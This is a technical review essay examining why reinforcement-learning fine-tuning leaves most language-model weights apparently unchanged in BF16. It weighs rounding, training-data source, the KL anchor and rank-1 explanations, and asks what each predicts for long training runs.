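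In these two models, more weights changed even in stretches where accuracy fell, which is a reason not to treat the number of changed weights as a measure of learning. *Sparsity Curse* interprets this pattern as a sign that the model was exploring various shortcuts. Noise is a simpler possibility, since benchmark accuracy can vary between checkpoints without any change in what the model is learning.

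The tolerance could also explain some of the decline in sparsity, if *Sparsity Curse* used the same threshold here as in its other comparisons. A small weight can change in BF16 early in training, but the change may not exceed the threshold until much later. Measured sparsity would then fall even if no new weights were changing. This matters less for PRIME, at least at the end of training, because the strict and loose tolerances give nearly the same result for the released model.

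### Counting changes one update at a time

Engineers who want to send only the changed weights to the machines that generate answers measure per-step sparsity exactly, because the training and generation copies of the model must match bit for bit.

Miahi and Belilovsky took the most controlled measurements while working on a transmission method called PULSE. They trained five models on mathematics for 400 updates each, with four random seeds. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama with 3 billion and Gemma with 4 billion. On average, an update left about 99 percent of the weights unchanged, and every update left more than 98 percent.

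Per-step sparsity was also steady over time. It dipped to about 98 percent around update 20, when the learning rate finished its gradual warm-up to full value. It recovered within another 20 to 30 updates and then stayed between about 99 and 99.5 percent until the end. Even when the system generated new answers only once every 32 updates, and so trained on out-of-date ones, each update still left over 98.5 percent of the weights unchanged.

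Miahi and Belilovsky also used PULSE outside the laboratory to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on mathematics and one on code. Volunteers' machines generated answers and sent them to a central trainer over the public internet. Each transmission of weight changes averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy of the model, and covered up to eight updates. The size stayed stable throughout training, which is indirect evidence that later updates didn't change more weights than earlier ones.

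The way a system combines updates can lower these figures. In another experiment, four trainers each made four or eight updates independently before the system merged their changes with a further optimizer step. Between one merged model and the next, 93.9 to 95.7 percent of the weights stayed the same, compared with the 98 percent or more that Miahi and Belilovsky found across eight ordinary updates. The share was lower even though the trainers used a learning rate one third as high.

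Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, extend the measurements to much larger models. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in five ways: with GRPO and two related algorithms, with generation and training running at the same time, and on agentic tasks. In BF16, 99.30 to 99.40 percent of the weights stayed the same from one transmission to the next. They also tested models with 8, 106 and 671 billion parameters. The updates to all of these models were at least 98 percent sparse from the first transmission, and sparsity for the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose above 99.5 percent within a few steps.

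Hu and colleagues also counted the changes from the GRPO run in several number formats:

| Format | Weights that changed between transmissions |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master weights | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Nearly every weight moved a little, and the format determined how much of the movement was visible. In the last row, FP8 showed only about a ninth as many changes as BF16, which supports the suspicion that a large part of what training changed in R1-Zero is not visible in its 8-bit files. The ratio could be quite different over a whole run, because small movements have time to add up.

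The experiment also helps show whether mixture-of-experts models look sparse because some experts get almost no training. Hu and colleagues tracked the expert matrices of the 30-billion-parameter model over ten transmissions. About 98 percent of the matrices changed every time, and only 0.46 percent never changed. Idle experts are therefore not the main reason for high per-step sparsity in this model. The test is weak, though, because a matrix counts as changed if even one of its values changes. Some experts could still have received far fewer changes than others.

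Hu and colleagues don't establish what happens late in a long run. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, but did so to confirm that sending only the changed weights produces the same rewards as sending all of them. They describe their sparsity figures as averages over an entire run without saying how long it was, and their step-by-step trends cover roughly the first ten transmissions. Over the first eight, the share of changed weights fell from about 0.75 percent to below 0.56 percent. Miahi and Belilovsky also saw sparsity rise early, as the optimizer settled after warm-up, but it then stayed flat, so the early trend shouldn't be extrapolated to thousands of steps.

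There is even less evidence from commercial training runs. According to Hu and colleagues, Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, has roughly a trillion parameters and sends only changed weights during agentic training. This suggests the changes were sparse enough to make the method worthwhile. However, Hu and colleagues give no sparsity figure for it and note that the public report doesn't fully disclose how Cursor encodes the changes.

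### From one update to a whole run

Per-step sparsity alone doesn't determine net sparsity. If each of 400 updates changed a new random 1 percent of the weights, only about 1.8 percent (0.99^400) would be untouched at the end, compared with 99 percent if every update changed the same weights. Miahi and Belilovsky compared models up to 32 updates apart, and their results are much closer to the second case.

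| Updates between the two models | Unchanged weights, measured | Unchanged weights if each update changed a random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 99% | 99% |
| 8 | above 98% | 92.3% |
| 32 | above 97% | 72.5% |
| 400 | not reported | 1.8% |

The 32 updates make about 32 changes for every 100 weights, but fewer than 3 weights in 100 are different at the end, so some weights must have changed many times. They may have kept moving in one direction or gone back and forth between two neighbouring BF16 values, as a weight near a rounding boundary easily could. Over a long run, a weight that keeps moving in one direction would end up far from where it started, unlike one that flips between two values.

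The measured sparsity may be somewhat higher than standard training systems would produce. In an appendix, Miahi and Belilovsky call their main results "pure BF16" and explain that such training permanently loses any change too small for the format. Training with 32-bit master weights would keep these changes, so more weights should differ after 32 updates. They repeated the experiment with master weights on one model and found per-step sparsity above 99.4 percent, but they report no comparison across longer gaps for that run.

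Hu and colleagues measured repetition more directly by calculating, for each transmission, what share of the changed weights had already changed in an earlier one. The share was 45 to 52 percent at the first step they report and 72 to 77 percent by the tenth. Random changes at the same rate would have produced a share of only about 6 percent by the tenth step. Because the measure covers every earlier transmission, it includes weights that changed and then changed back, which a comparison of two models would miss.

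The remaining quarter matters more for a long run. By the tenth step, 23 to 28 percent of the changed weights were changing for the first time. With 0.56 percent of weights changing per step, that is about 0.13 to 0.16 percent of the whole model. If new weights kept changing at that rate for another 400 steps, more than half the model would have changed. The rate was falling over the ten steps and would probably fall further. In PRIME it must have fallen, if it was ever that high, because only 28 percent of the weights had visibly changed by the end. How many weights a long run changes depends largely on how quickly this rate falls after the first few hundred steps, which neither Hu and colleagues nor Miahi and Belilovsky report.

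ProRL, the long run, ended with 38.4 percent of its weights unchanged. If each of its updates also changed about 1 percent of the weights, but chose them at random, the expected number of untouched weights among the model's 1.5 billion would be far below one after 3,000 updates. ProRL had hundreds of millions left, so on this assumption its updates must also have changed the same weights repeatedly or moved many of them back to their original values. Repetition greatly slows the spread of changes, but in ProRL they still reached most of the weights.

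### The missing measurement

Anyone with regular checkpoints from a run of several thousand updates could check whether net sparsity eventually stops falling. One candidate is the training run for OLMo 3.1 Think, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. No one appears to have published a sparsity curve for it or for any other open run of comparable length.

A researcher could measure this by comparing each checkpoint with the starting model bit by bit in BF16, counting both the weights that differ now and the weights that differed at any earlier checkpoint. Plotting both totals against the number of updates on a logarithmic scale would make it easier to tell a slow decline in sparsity from a plateau. If each doubling of the run adds about the same number of changed weights, as in the hypothetical curve above, sparsity is still falling. If each doubling adds fewer than the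 last and the additions shrink towards zero, most of the weights that will visibly change have probably done so already. The learning rate would have to stay constant over the stretch being compared, because a falling learning rate can flatten the curve by itself.

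## Why most weights appear unchanged, and what that predicts for longer training

Without a sparsity curve from a run of several thousand updates, the best way to predict what happens in long training is to explain why so many weights look unchanged after short runs. Miahi and Belilovsky point to rounding, because most updates are too small to show in BF16. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the training data and argue that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it could have written itself. Zhu and colleagues combine rounding with a theory of where reinforcement learning changes a model.

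These explanations could all be partly right, but they imply different outcomes for long runs. If rounding hides small movements that add up, sparsity should fade as training continues. If the starting model makes particular weights more likely to change, some pattern might remain even after most stored values have changed.

### How rounding hides small updates

Nearly every weight receives a non-zero gradient at every update, but most weights appear unchanged because their new values round to the same BF16 number as before. Each BF16 number represents a small interval, or cell, of values that round to it, and a weight's stored value changes only when the weight leaves its cell.

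A weight in the middle of its cell has to move half the gap between neighbouring BF16 values to leave it. For a weight between 2^e and 2^(e+1), this distance is 2^(e−8), which is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky use 1/256 as a rule of thumb.

A weight of 0.02 has a cell about 0.00012 wide, so the edge is about 0.000061 away. If each update moves the weight by 0.000001 in the same direction, it reaches the edge after about 61 updates. If the updates are the same size but go up or down at random, most of the movement cancels, and the weight's typical distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of updates. Reaching the edge then takes about 61², or 3,700, updates on average.

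The figure of 0.000001 is realistic because Adam moves most weights by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Leaving out a small constant, Adam changes a weight by

η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If all the gradients double, m and √v both double and the update stays the same. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that the ratio m/√v can't exceed 10 with the default settings in PyTorch, or about 1.4 with the settings that many language model developers use. They expect it to be close to 1 or lower in practice, but haven't measured it during training. Even a ratio of 10 would move the weight in the example less than a sixth of the way to the edge of its cell.

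This can explain most of the per-step sparsity in their experiments. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update is smaller than 1/256 of any weight above about 0.00077. In the five models they examined, 94.8 to 97.6 percent of the weights were larger than that. Based on weight sizes alone, roughly 95 to 98 percent of stored values should stay unchanged after an update, slightly below the 99 percent they observed. They attribute the difference to gradients that change sign and partly cancel, and to weights near the middle of their cells.

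### What rounding predicts for a long run

Small weights have narrow cells, so their stored values should change first. The table repeats the calculation for other weights, again with updates of 0.000001. It assumes that the system keeps 32-bit master weights and that each weight starts in the middle of its cell, as it does when training begins from a BF16 model.

| Weight | Distance to the edge of its cell | Updates needed, all in one direction | Updates needed on average, random directions |
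|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 4 | about 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 31 | about 930 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 61 | about 3,700 |
| 0.05 | 0.00012 | 122 | about 15,000 |

Most weights in real models fall within this range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Miahi and Belilovsky found that half the weights are smaller than 0.0099 and 95 percent are smaller than 0.032. With random updates of this size, a typical weight in that model would leave its cell after around 900 updates, while some of the largest would need around 15,000.

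If rounding explains the sparsity, then sparsity should keep falling as training continues, but more and more slowly, because the stored values of small weights change early and those of larger weights take longer. Rounding would not make sparsity settle at 80 percent or any other level, although the decline could look like a plateau over a few hundred updates.

If the directions of the updates are random, the learning rate matters even more than the length of the run. Tripling it cuts the distance to the edge of a cell, measured in steps, to a third, and the average number of random updates needed to get there to a ninth. After 1,280 updates of 0.000001, the number in a 320-step run by Zhu and colleagues, about 9 percent of the weights near 0.02 would have a different stored value. After 10,400 updates, the number in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the share would be about 55 percent, or about 84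 percent at DeepSeek's learning rate, which was three times as high.

Real updates aren't random. A weight that training keeps pushing the same way would leave its cell much sooner than random updates would move it out, while a weight that training pulls back whenever it drifts might never leave. Weight decay, an optional setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, also pushes consistently in one direction. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000003, it would shrink a weight by about 0.3 percent over 10,400 updates, which is enough by itself to move many weights out of their cells.

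Two technical choices could keep sparsity high in a long run. The simpler one is to train without 32-bit master weights. Rounding then discards any update too small to change the stored value, so small updates can't accumulate. A weight of 0.02 would never change at a learning rate of 0.000001, because even Adam's largest possible update is too small. The other choice is to store the finished model in a coarser format. In FP8, the format of R1-Zero's released files, the same weight would need roughly 1,000 updates in the same direction, or a million in random directions, before its stored value changed.

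### Raising the learning rate and storing more digits

If rounding explains the sparsity, larger updates or a finer number format should make it disappear. When Zhu and colleagues made the updates larger by raising the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. This supports the explanation, but they don't give the learning rates or the resulting percentages, so we can't tell how strong the effect is.

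Miahi and Belilovsky's system compressed each transmission of weight changes about 130-fold in a live deployment with a learning rate of 0.000001, and about 79-fold in benchmark tests at 0.000003. The lower rate went with fewer visible changes, even though one transmission in the deployment could cover up to eight updates. The comparison is rough because the deployment and the tests also differed in other ways, including the hardware and the settings for Adam.

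Developers can't raise the learning rate very far. When Miahi and Belilovsky tried a range of rates with GRPO, training became unstable above about 0.000005. Per-step sparsity is therefore high partly because reinforcement learning needs small updates to remain stable.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used a finer format instead. They studied why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it already knew than supervised fine-tuning does. One explanation they considered was that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. When they repeated the same training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but their weight updates were not sparse at all. They describe the test briefly and give no percentages, but the result fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that more than 99 percent of the 32-bit master weights change between transmissions.

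The 32-bit test is good evidence that most "unchanged" weights do move. It also suggests that these hidden movements contribute little to performance in a run of that length, since the BF16 models did just as well. They could matter more in a longer run, where they have time to grow much larger.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't fully explain the unchanged weights. Their training software keeps the optimizer's values in 32 bits, so small changes accumulate. In their view, a weight can keep the same stored value for a whole run only if training is consistently biased towards changing other weights.

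This argument doesn't hold for runs as short as these, which used a learning rate of 0.000001 and made between 600 and 2,000 updates. A weight of 0.02 needs about 3,700 random updates before its stored value changes, so most weights of that size would appear unchanged even without any bias. Evidence for a bias therefore has to come from where the changes occur.

### Training on the model's own answers

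Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the main cause of sparsity is the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains it on text written by people or other models, which it may have been unlikely to produce.

They tested this by comparing training methods on text that was familiar or unfamiliar to the model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a useful case because it is supervised but uses the model's own answers. It samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. RAFT++ repeats this with new samples. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, which may or may not resemble what the model would write.

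| Training method | Model | Text close to the model's own? | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 91.2% |
| RAFT++ | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 69.4% |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 81.4% |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | no | 6.8% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | no | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | no | 6.8% |

The split is striking, because the same method gives very different results on different text. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged in one case and about 7 percent in two others. (The text of the paper gives 6.8 percent for Zephyr instead of 7.7, the same figure as for both dense Llama runs, so one of these entries may be a mistake. The contrast would survive it.)

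The proposed mechanism needs some revision, however, because Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so smaller gradients don't lead to smaller updates. A more plausible explanation is how consistently the gradients point in the same direction. If a model trained on all of its own answers without filtering, the expected gradient would be zero, because an increase in the probability of some answers has to come from others. Only the selection of correct answers creates a consistent push. Unfamiliar text pushes the model towards that text's style and vocabulary in every batch, so more of the updates may agree, and a weight of 0.02 could leave its rounding cell after closer to 61 updates than 3,700.

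Researchers could easily test this version by saving the 32-bit weights at regular intervals and dividing each weight's final distance from its starting point by the total distance it travelled. If the source of the text matters in this way, the ratio should be much lower when models train on their own answers.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Learning rates could explain some or all of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates. At a typical supervised fine-tuning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.02 would round to a different stored value after about 6 updates in the same direction or 37 in random directions. A few hundred updates would change most stored values, regardless of the training text.

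Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the learning rates in their discussion of these tests or say that they matched them. The DPO results are their best evidence that the text matters, because developers tend to use similar settings for the same method, but the runs could still have differed in learning rate, batch size or number of updates. The rejection sampling result is harder to interpret, because a researcher might use either a typical supervised learning rate or a much lower one.

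A fair comparison would train two copies of the same starting model, one on its own correct answers and the other on correct answers from another source, with the same learning rate and number of updates, then repeat both runs at a higher learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues may already have much of the data, since they trained dozens of models by reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with different hyperparameters. They report accuracy and forgetting, but not each model's sparsity. Until someone makes the comparison, it is reasonable to think that the source of the text has some effect, but not that it explains the whole gap between 7 and 91 percent.

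### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a reason why training on a model's own answers might also limit how far its behaviour moves in a long run. They prove that sampling the model's answers to a question and keeping only the correct ones gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model, out of all distributions with perfect accuracy. This divergence equals −ln p, where p is the model's success rate, so it is about 0.69 when p is 50 percent and 0.11 when p is 90 percent.

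They then extend the argument from one round of filtering to a complete run. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) should converge on the perfect solution closest to the starting model. This would limit the whole run, however many updates it took. The proof assumes that the set of models the training can reach is convex, meaning that blending the output probabilities of any two models in the set gives another model in the set. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition.

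Experiments support a weaker version of the claim. On a set of science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from the model's own correct answers with two methods that use text from other sources. The two methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. However, they say that reinforcement learning on large language models is too expensive to run easily to convergence, which a theorem about the end of training would require.

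They did reach convergence with a small image classifier that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model than ordinary supervised training did. But supervised training on labels they had chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting, which suggests that reinforcement learning tends towards nearby solutions but doesn't always reach the closest one.

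Many weights can also change while a model's answers stay nearly the same, because many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same probabilities. Random updates could keep moving the model among these sets for as long as training continued. Even if the theorem held for language models, stored values could therefore keep changing in a long run after accuracy had stopped improving.

### The KL penalty and gradient clipping

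The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its reference model, had little effect on sparsity when Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of GRPO. With the penalty, 69.8 percent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 68.8 percent without it. They also report that gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient, has little effect.

Both results are easy to explain. Gradient clipping mostly rescales the gradient, and Adam's update hardly depends on the gradient's scale. At the start of a run, the model is usually identical to the reference, so the KL penalty has no effect, and its effect grows only as the two move apart. A short run may end before the penalty has much effect.

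The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a KL penalty over thousands of updates, where a penalty with a fixed reference model could matter much more. R1-Zero's run had no fixed reference model, however. DeepSeek's resets divided the run into 26 periods, and each new period used the current model as its reference, so the penalty didn't count earlier movement.

### The Three-Gate Theory

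Zhu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in what they call the Three-Gate Theory. Each "gate" describes something that happens to an update on its way to the stored weights:

- **KL anchor:** each update changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move.
- **Model geometry:** the structure of the starting model steers the movement away from its principal directions, the ones along which its weight matrices are largest.
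- **Precision:** BF16 hides the smallest movements, so the weights that training moves least appear unchanged.

For the KL anchor, they derive a limit on the size of a single update. If the update changes the output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most K, then for small K

‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K / μ), approximately

The left side is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. μ is a lower bound on the Fisher information in the directions that training uses, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in those directions. If K is 0.0001 and μ is 0.01, the update can't be longer than about 0.14.

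The limit assumes that the output probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, that K is small enough for an approximation to hold, and that μ is greater than zero. These assumptions are hard to check. If some directions have almost no effect on the output, μ is close to zero and the limit allows very large movements. Reducing μ from 0.01 to 0.0001 in the example raises the limit from 0.14 to 1.4. Zhu and colleagues don't measure μ, because calculating this kind of sensitivity takes too much computation for large reasoning models.

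The first two parts of the theory are also in tension. According to the second, training steers its updates towards directions that hardly affect the output, but the KL limit restricts movement least in those directions. The theory can therefore explain why training avoids disturbing the model's behaviour, but it gives no strong reason to expect the weights to change little.

Adam limits the size of each update more concretely. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, moving each weight by 0.000001 makes an update with a length of about 0.04. This limit follows from the learning rate alone and applies equally to supervised fine-tuning. The KL anchor may still affect which updates training makes, but it isn't needed to explain why each update is small.

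### Testing whether the starting model steers the changes

The idea of steering is the most distinctive part of the theory, and Zhu and colleagues tested it by rewriting parts of a model without altering what it computes. In an attention block, the value matrix W_v transforms information from earlier tokens, and the output matrix W_o transforms the result again. Rotating both matrices with the same rotation matrix R leaves the final result as it was, because the two rotations cancel:

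A W_v R (W_o R)ᵀ = A W_v R Rᵀ W_oᵀ = A W_v W_oᵀ

Here A is the block's input. The block's outputs stay the same, but its individual weights change. The researchers also permuted the attention heads, which are parallel units inside the block, by moving each head's weights to another head's position. This also leaves the output unchanged.

In one experiment, researchers rotated and permuted layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, and rotated layer 25. After reinforcement learning, they measured how much the positions of the changed weights overlapped with those in a run from the original model. The overlap fell to about the level of chance in the altered layers. It remained high in the other layers, as it did between two runs from the original model.

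The test shows that the pattern depends on the starting model's weights. If the network's design or the training software produced it, the same positions should have changed in the altered layers too. Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude that the model's geometry causes the bias.

Weight size is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. A smaller update is enough to change a small weight's stored BF16 value, so two runs from the same model would change many of the same weights even if the updates were random. Rotating a matrix mixes its values and puts the small weights in new positions, which would also reduce the overlap. Permuting the heads moves the small weights too. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they mapped the permuted positions back to the original ones before counting. If they didn't, the overlap could fall to chance even if training changed exactly the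 same weights.

The same problem affects their evidence that training avoids principal directions. They approximated each weight matrix by its largest singular components and called the weights with the largest values in this approximation "principal weights". Training changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict and more of the weights with small values. But principal weights tend to be large in the original matrix too, and large weights have wide rounding cells, so a small update is more likely to leave them unchanged. Most of the principal weights that did change were small in the original matrix, which is what rounding would produce.

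Steering could still act alongside rounding. A better test would compare weights of similar size, or measure movement in the 32-bit master weights, where the width of BF16 cells doesn't matter. If principal weights also moved less in the master weights, that would be good evidence of a bias that a finer number format doesn't remove. The distinction matters for long runs because a pattern caused by the order in which weights leave their cells will disappear once most of them have left.

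### Why small steps can still add up to a large change

Even if the KL anchor works exactly as the theory describes, it limits only the size of each update. If all T updates point the same way, the total movement can reach T times that limit. If their directions are independent, the total is typically about √T times the size of one update. For R1-Zero's 10,400 updates, these multipliers are 10,400 and about 102.

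The KL divergence from the starting model can grow even faster than the distance from it, because for small movements the divergence rises with the square of the distance. If each update contributes a divergence of 0.00001, a thousand independent updates would produce a total of about 0.01. If they all pointed the same way, the formula would give 10, which is a million times the divergence of one update and far beyond the range where the approximation is reliable. Both outcomes are compatible with the same limit on each step.

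Zhu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence in a run without a KL penalty and found that it rose steadily. They present the lack of explosive growth as evidence that the divergence is under control. But the steady rise also means that the model kept moving further from its starting point during training. Over many more updates, this could add up to a large change even if no single update were unusual.

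Training on the model's own answers has a similar limitation. At update 5,000, the model learns from answers that are probable for it at that point but might have been very improbable for the starting model. This may keep each step small, but it keeps the model close to its recent versions, not necessarily to the starting one.

### What might last after sparsity fades

Under these explanations, high net sparsity is the feature of the weight changes least likely to last in a long run with 32-bit master weights. Other features could last longer, such as where the changes occur. Zhu and colleagues found the same rows and columns prominent throughout their 1,280-update run. A map of changed and unchanged weights will become less useful for studying the location of changes as a run gets longer, because it looks uniform once nearly every stored value has changed. Researchers would have to map how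 far each weight moved instead.

Singular values are another candidate. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions, and the largest ones belong to the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues compared singular values before and after training and measured how far the principal directions rotated. In the long ProRL run, which changed over 60 percent of the stored weights, the largest singular values stayed nearly the same and their directions hardly rotated. Zhu and colleagues show this only in graphs, without giving the numbers, but the run is one of the longest open ones available. They report the same pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning to search the web, fix software or use other tools.

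There is no contradiction between widespread changes and stable singular values. A standard theorem says that the combined shift in a matrix's singular values, relative to their original size, can't exceed the relative size of the update:

‖σ(W + ΔW) − σ(W)‖ / ‖σ(W)‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

Here σ(W) is the list of W's singular values, and a matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If every weight moved to a neighbouring BF16 value, sparsity would be zero, but each weight would change by less than 0.8 percent, so the singular values could shift by no more than 0.8 percent overall.

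In a much longer run, with 10,400 random updates of 0.000003 each, a weight would typically end up about 0.0003 from where it started. If the weights in a matrix are all around 0.02 in size, that is a relative change of about 1.5 percent, which is also about the most the singular values could shift. About 84 percent of the stored values would nevertheless differ from their starting values. If all the updates had gone in the same direction, each weight would have moved by 0.031, more than its own size, and the theorem would not guarantee stable singular values.

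ProRL's stable singular values therefore suggest either that its total movement was small compared with the weights or that it fell mainly outside the principal directions, but they don't show which. The principal directions would also rotate very little after a small random change, provided that the singular values on either side of the cut-off were well separated. Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with similar accuracy in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning disturbed the singular values and directions more, but it may also have made a larger overall change. The missing comparison is with random changes of the same size as ProRL's, added to the starting model. If these rotated the principal directions more than ProRL did, steering would be the better explanation.

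A long run could preserve the broad structure of every weight matrix, including its singular values, and still produce a model that answers very differently. In the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the largest singular value of the weight change explained 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the models' outputs explained 96 percent. They also found cases where small movements in the weights caused forgetting and large ones didn't.

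## Whether the change remains low-rank as training continues

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning update matrices reach 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the highest possible numerical rank, so the changes point in almost every available direction. Cai and colleagues found that one direction in each matrix is enough to reproduce over 99 percent of the trained model's accuracy. Both findings can be true because numerical rank counts directions regardless of how large the change is in each one.

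Other studies report that the weights follow a nearly straight path during training. If so, longer training would mostly move the weights further in the direction set by the first few hundred steps. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random path would also pass several of the tests used.

### Counting directions and weighing them

Almost any scattered set of changes produces nearly full numerical rank. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing a random 1 percent of the entries alters about 41 weights per row, which is enough to make full rank almost certain. Even if training moved the 32-bit master weights along a single direction, rounding them to BF16 would turn that movement into an irregular pattern of jumps with a much higher rank. Numerical rank is therefore already close to its maximum after a short run, so it is of little use for studying long training.

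In a model trained with DAPO, Cai and colleagues found that the rank-1 part of the update, its main direction, had on average 19.3 percent of the full update's norm. This stands out from noise, because the largest direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers would have about 3 percent of the norm. But the squared norms of the parts add up to the whole, and by that measure the rank-1 part is only about 3.7 percent of the update.

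The rank-1 part has to be amplified to reproduce the effect of the full update. In their main test, Cai and colleagues multiplied it by about five to match the full update's norm. When they varied the amplification, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at around 70 percent of the full norm, which is still between three and four times the part's natural size. Several of the other large directions also improved reasoning when tested alone, though by less. The trained model probably gets its gain from several directions together, and one of them can replace the rest when amplified. Removing the rank-1 part and keeping everything else would show how much the model depends on it.

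### What the rank-1 test covers

Cai and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, as well as a 4-billion-parameter model that learned poker by playing against itself. Some of the models were public. The researchers trained others on mathematics with a learning rate of 0.000001, and stopped each run when the average reward had not improved for five steps in a row. They don't report how many steps this took. This rule tends to end a run at its first plateau, so the results provide little evidence about training that continues past one.

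The abstract reports that the rank-1 model recovers over 99 percent of the performance gains, but that figure is the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's accuracy. This ratio can differ a lot from the share of the gain recovered. If training raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent and the rank-1 model scores 76 percent, its relative accuracy is 95 percent, but it has recovered only 80 percent of the gain.

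The table shows the results of the rank-1 test for different training methods. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's answers. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the answers itself and the stronger model guides the training.

| Method | Average norm of the update | Rank-1 share of the norm | Relative accuracy of the rank-1 model on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
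| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that rank-1 dominance is a distinctive feature of reinforcement learning, but the size of the updates is a serious alternative explanation. The fine-tuning update is roughly a thousand times as large as the DAPO update, and the test multiplies its rank-1 part by 13 to match the size of the full update. This damaged the model, since its relative accuracy was 2.5 percent even though its starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, can already solve most MATH problems. A fairer test would try the fine-tuning direction at a range of smaller sizes.

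For long runs, the trend during training matters more than the final score. In the mathematics runs, the rank-1 model was slightly worse than the full model at early checkpoints but caught up later, which suggests that the main direction became clearer over time. In the poker run, the two models won equally often 60 percent of the way through training, but by the end the full model won 65 percent of its games and the rank-1 model 62 percent. This may point to the opposite trend, but a three-point gap could easily be noise.

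Cai and colleagues also used these results to build a forecasting method, AlphaRL. It fits a linear relation between each checkpoint's rank-1 part and its relative accuracy, then solves for the update that should give a relative accuracy of 1. With an update predicted from the first 40 percent of a DAPO run, the model averaged 53.31 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 53.38 percent for the finished model. For GRPO, the model with the predicted update scored 49.42 percent and the finished model scored 51.52 percent.

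AlphaRL can't forecast what happens beyond the end of a run. Relative accuracy compares a checkpoint with the fully trained model, so the method as described requires the final accuracy in advance. It also relates the rank-1 directions to accuracy rather than to time, so its good fit doesn't show that the weights move at a steady rate.

### Forecasting a run with RELEX

RELEX, the method of Wei and colleagues, does make forecasts over time. It treats each weight matrix separately:

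1. Stack the early checkpoints' differences from the starting weights, as for trajectory rank, and find the single direction that best describes them all.
2. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along that direction, which gives one number per checkpoint.
3. Fit a straight line to those numbers, extend it to a later step, and add that much of the direction to the starting weights.

Suppose a matrix has moved 0.1 along its direction at step 25, 0.2 at step 50 and 0.3 at step 75. A line through these points reaches 2.0 at step 500, so RELEX adds 2.0 times the direction without further training.

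This direction describes the path over time and is not a rank-1 matrix, so a perfectly straight path can still have a full-rank update at every step. Cai and colleagues and Wei and colleagues report different findings under the same name.

Wei and colleagues tested RELEX on three models. They trained each model on the MATH dataset for 500 steps, until accuracy levelled off, and saved a checkpoint at every step. The table's forecasts for step 500 use the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest. All figures are percentages of MATH problems solved.

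| Model | Before training | After 500 real steps | Forecast for step 500 | Forecast for step 1,000 from 50 steps | Forecast for step 1,000 from 125 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 22.7 | 85.6 |

RELEX's forecasts for step 500 are impressive, but the task is easier than it sounds because most of the gain comes early. Its forecasts for step 100, made from the first 75 steps, already give between two thirds and five sixths of the final improvement. Wei and colleagues also tried four observation windows, and the headline results use the one that did best at step 500 for each model. Results differ by up to three points between windows, so choosing the best one afterward makes the method look slightly better than it is.

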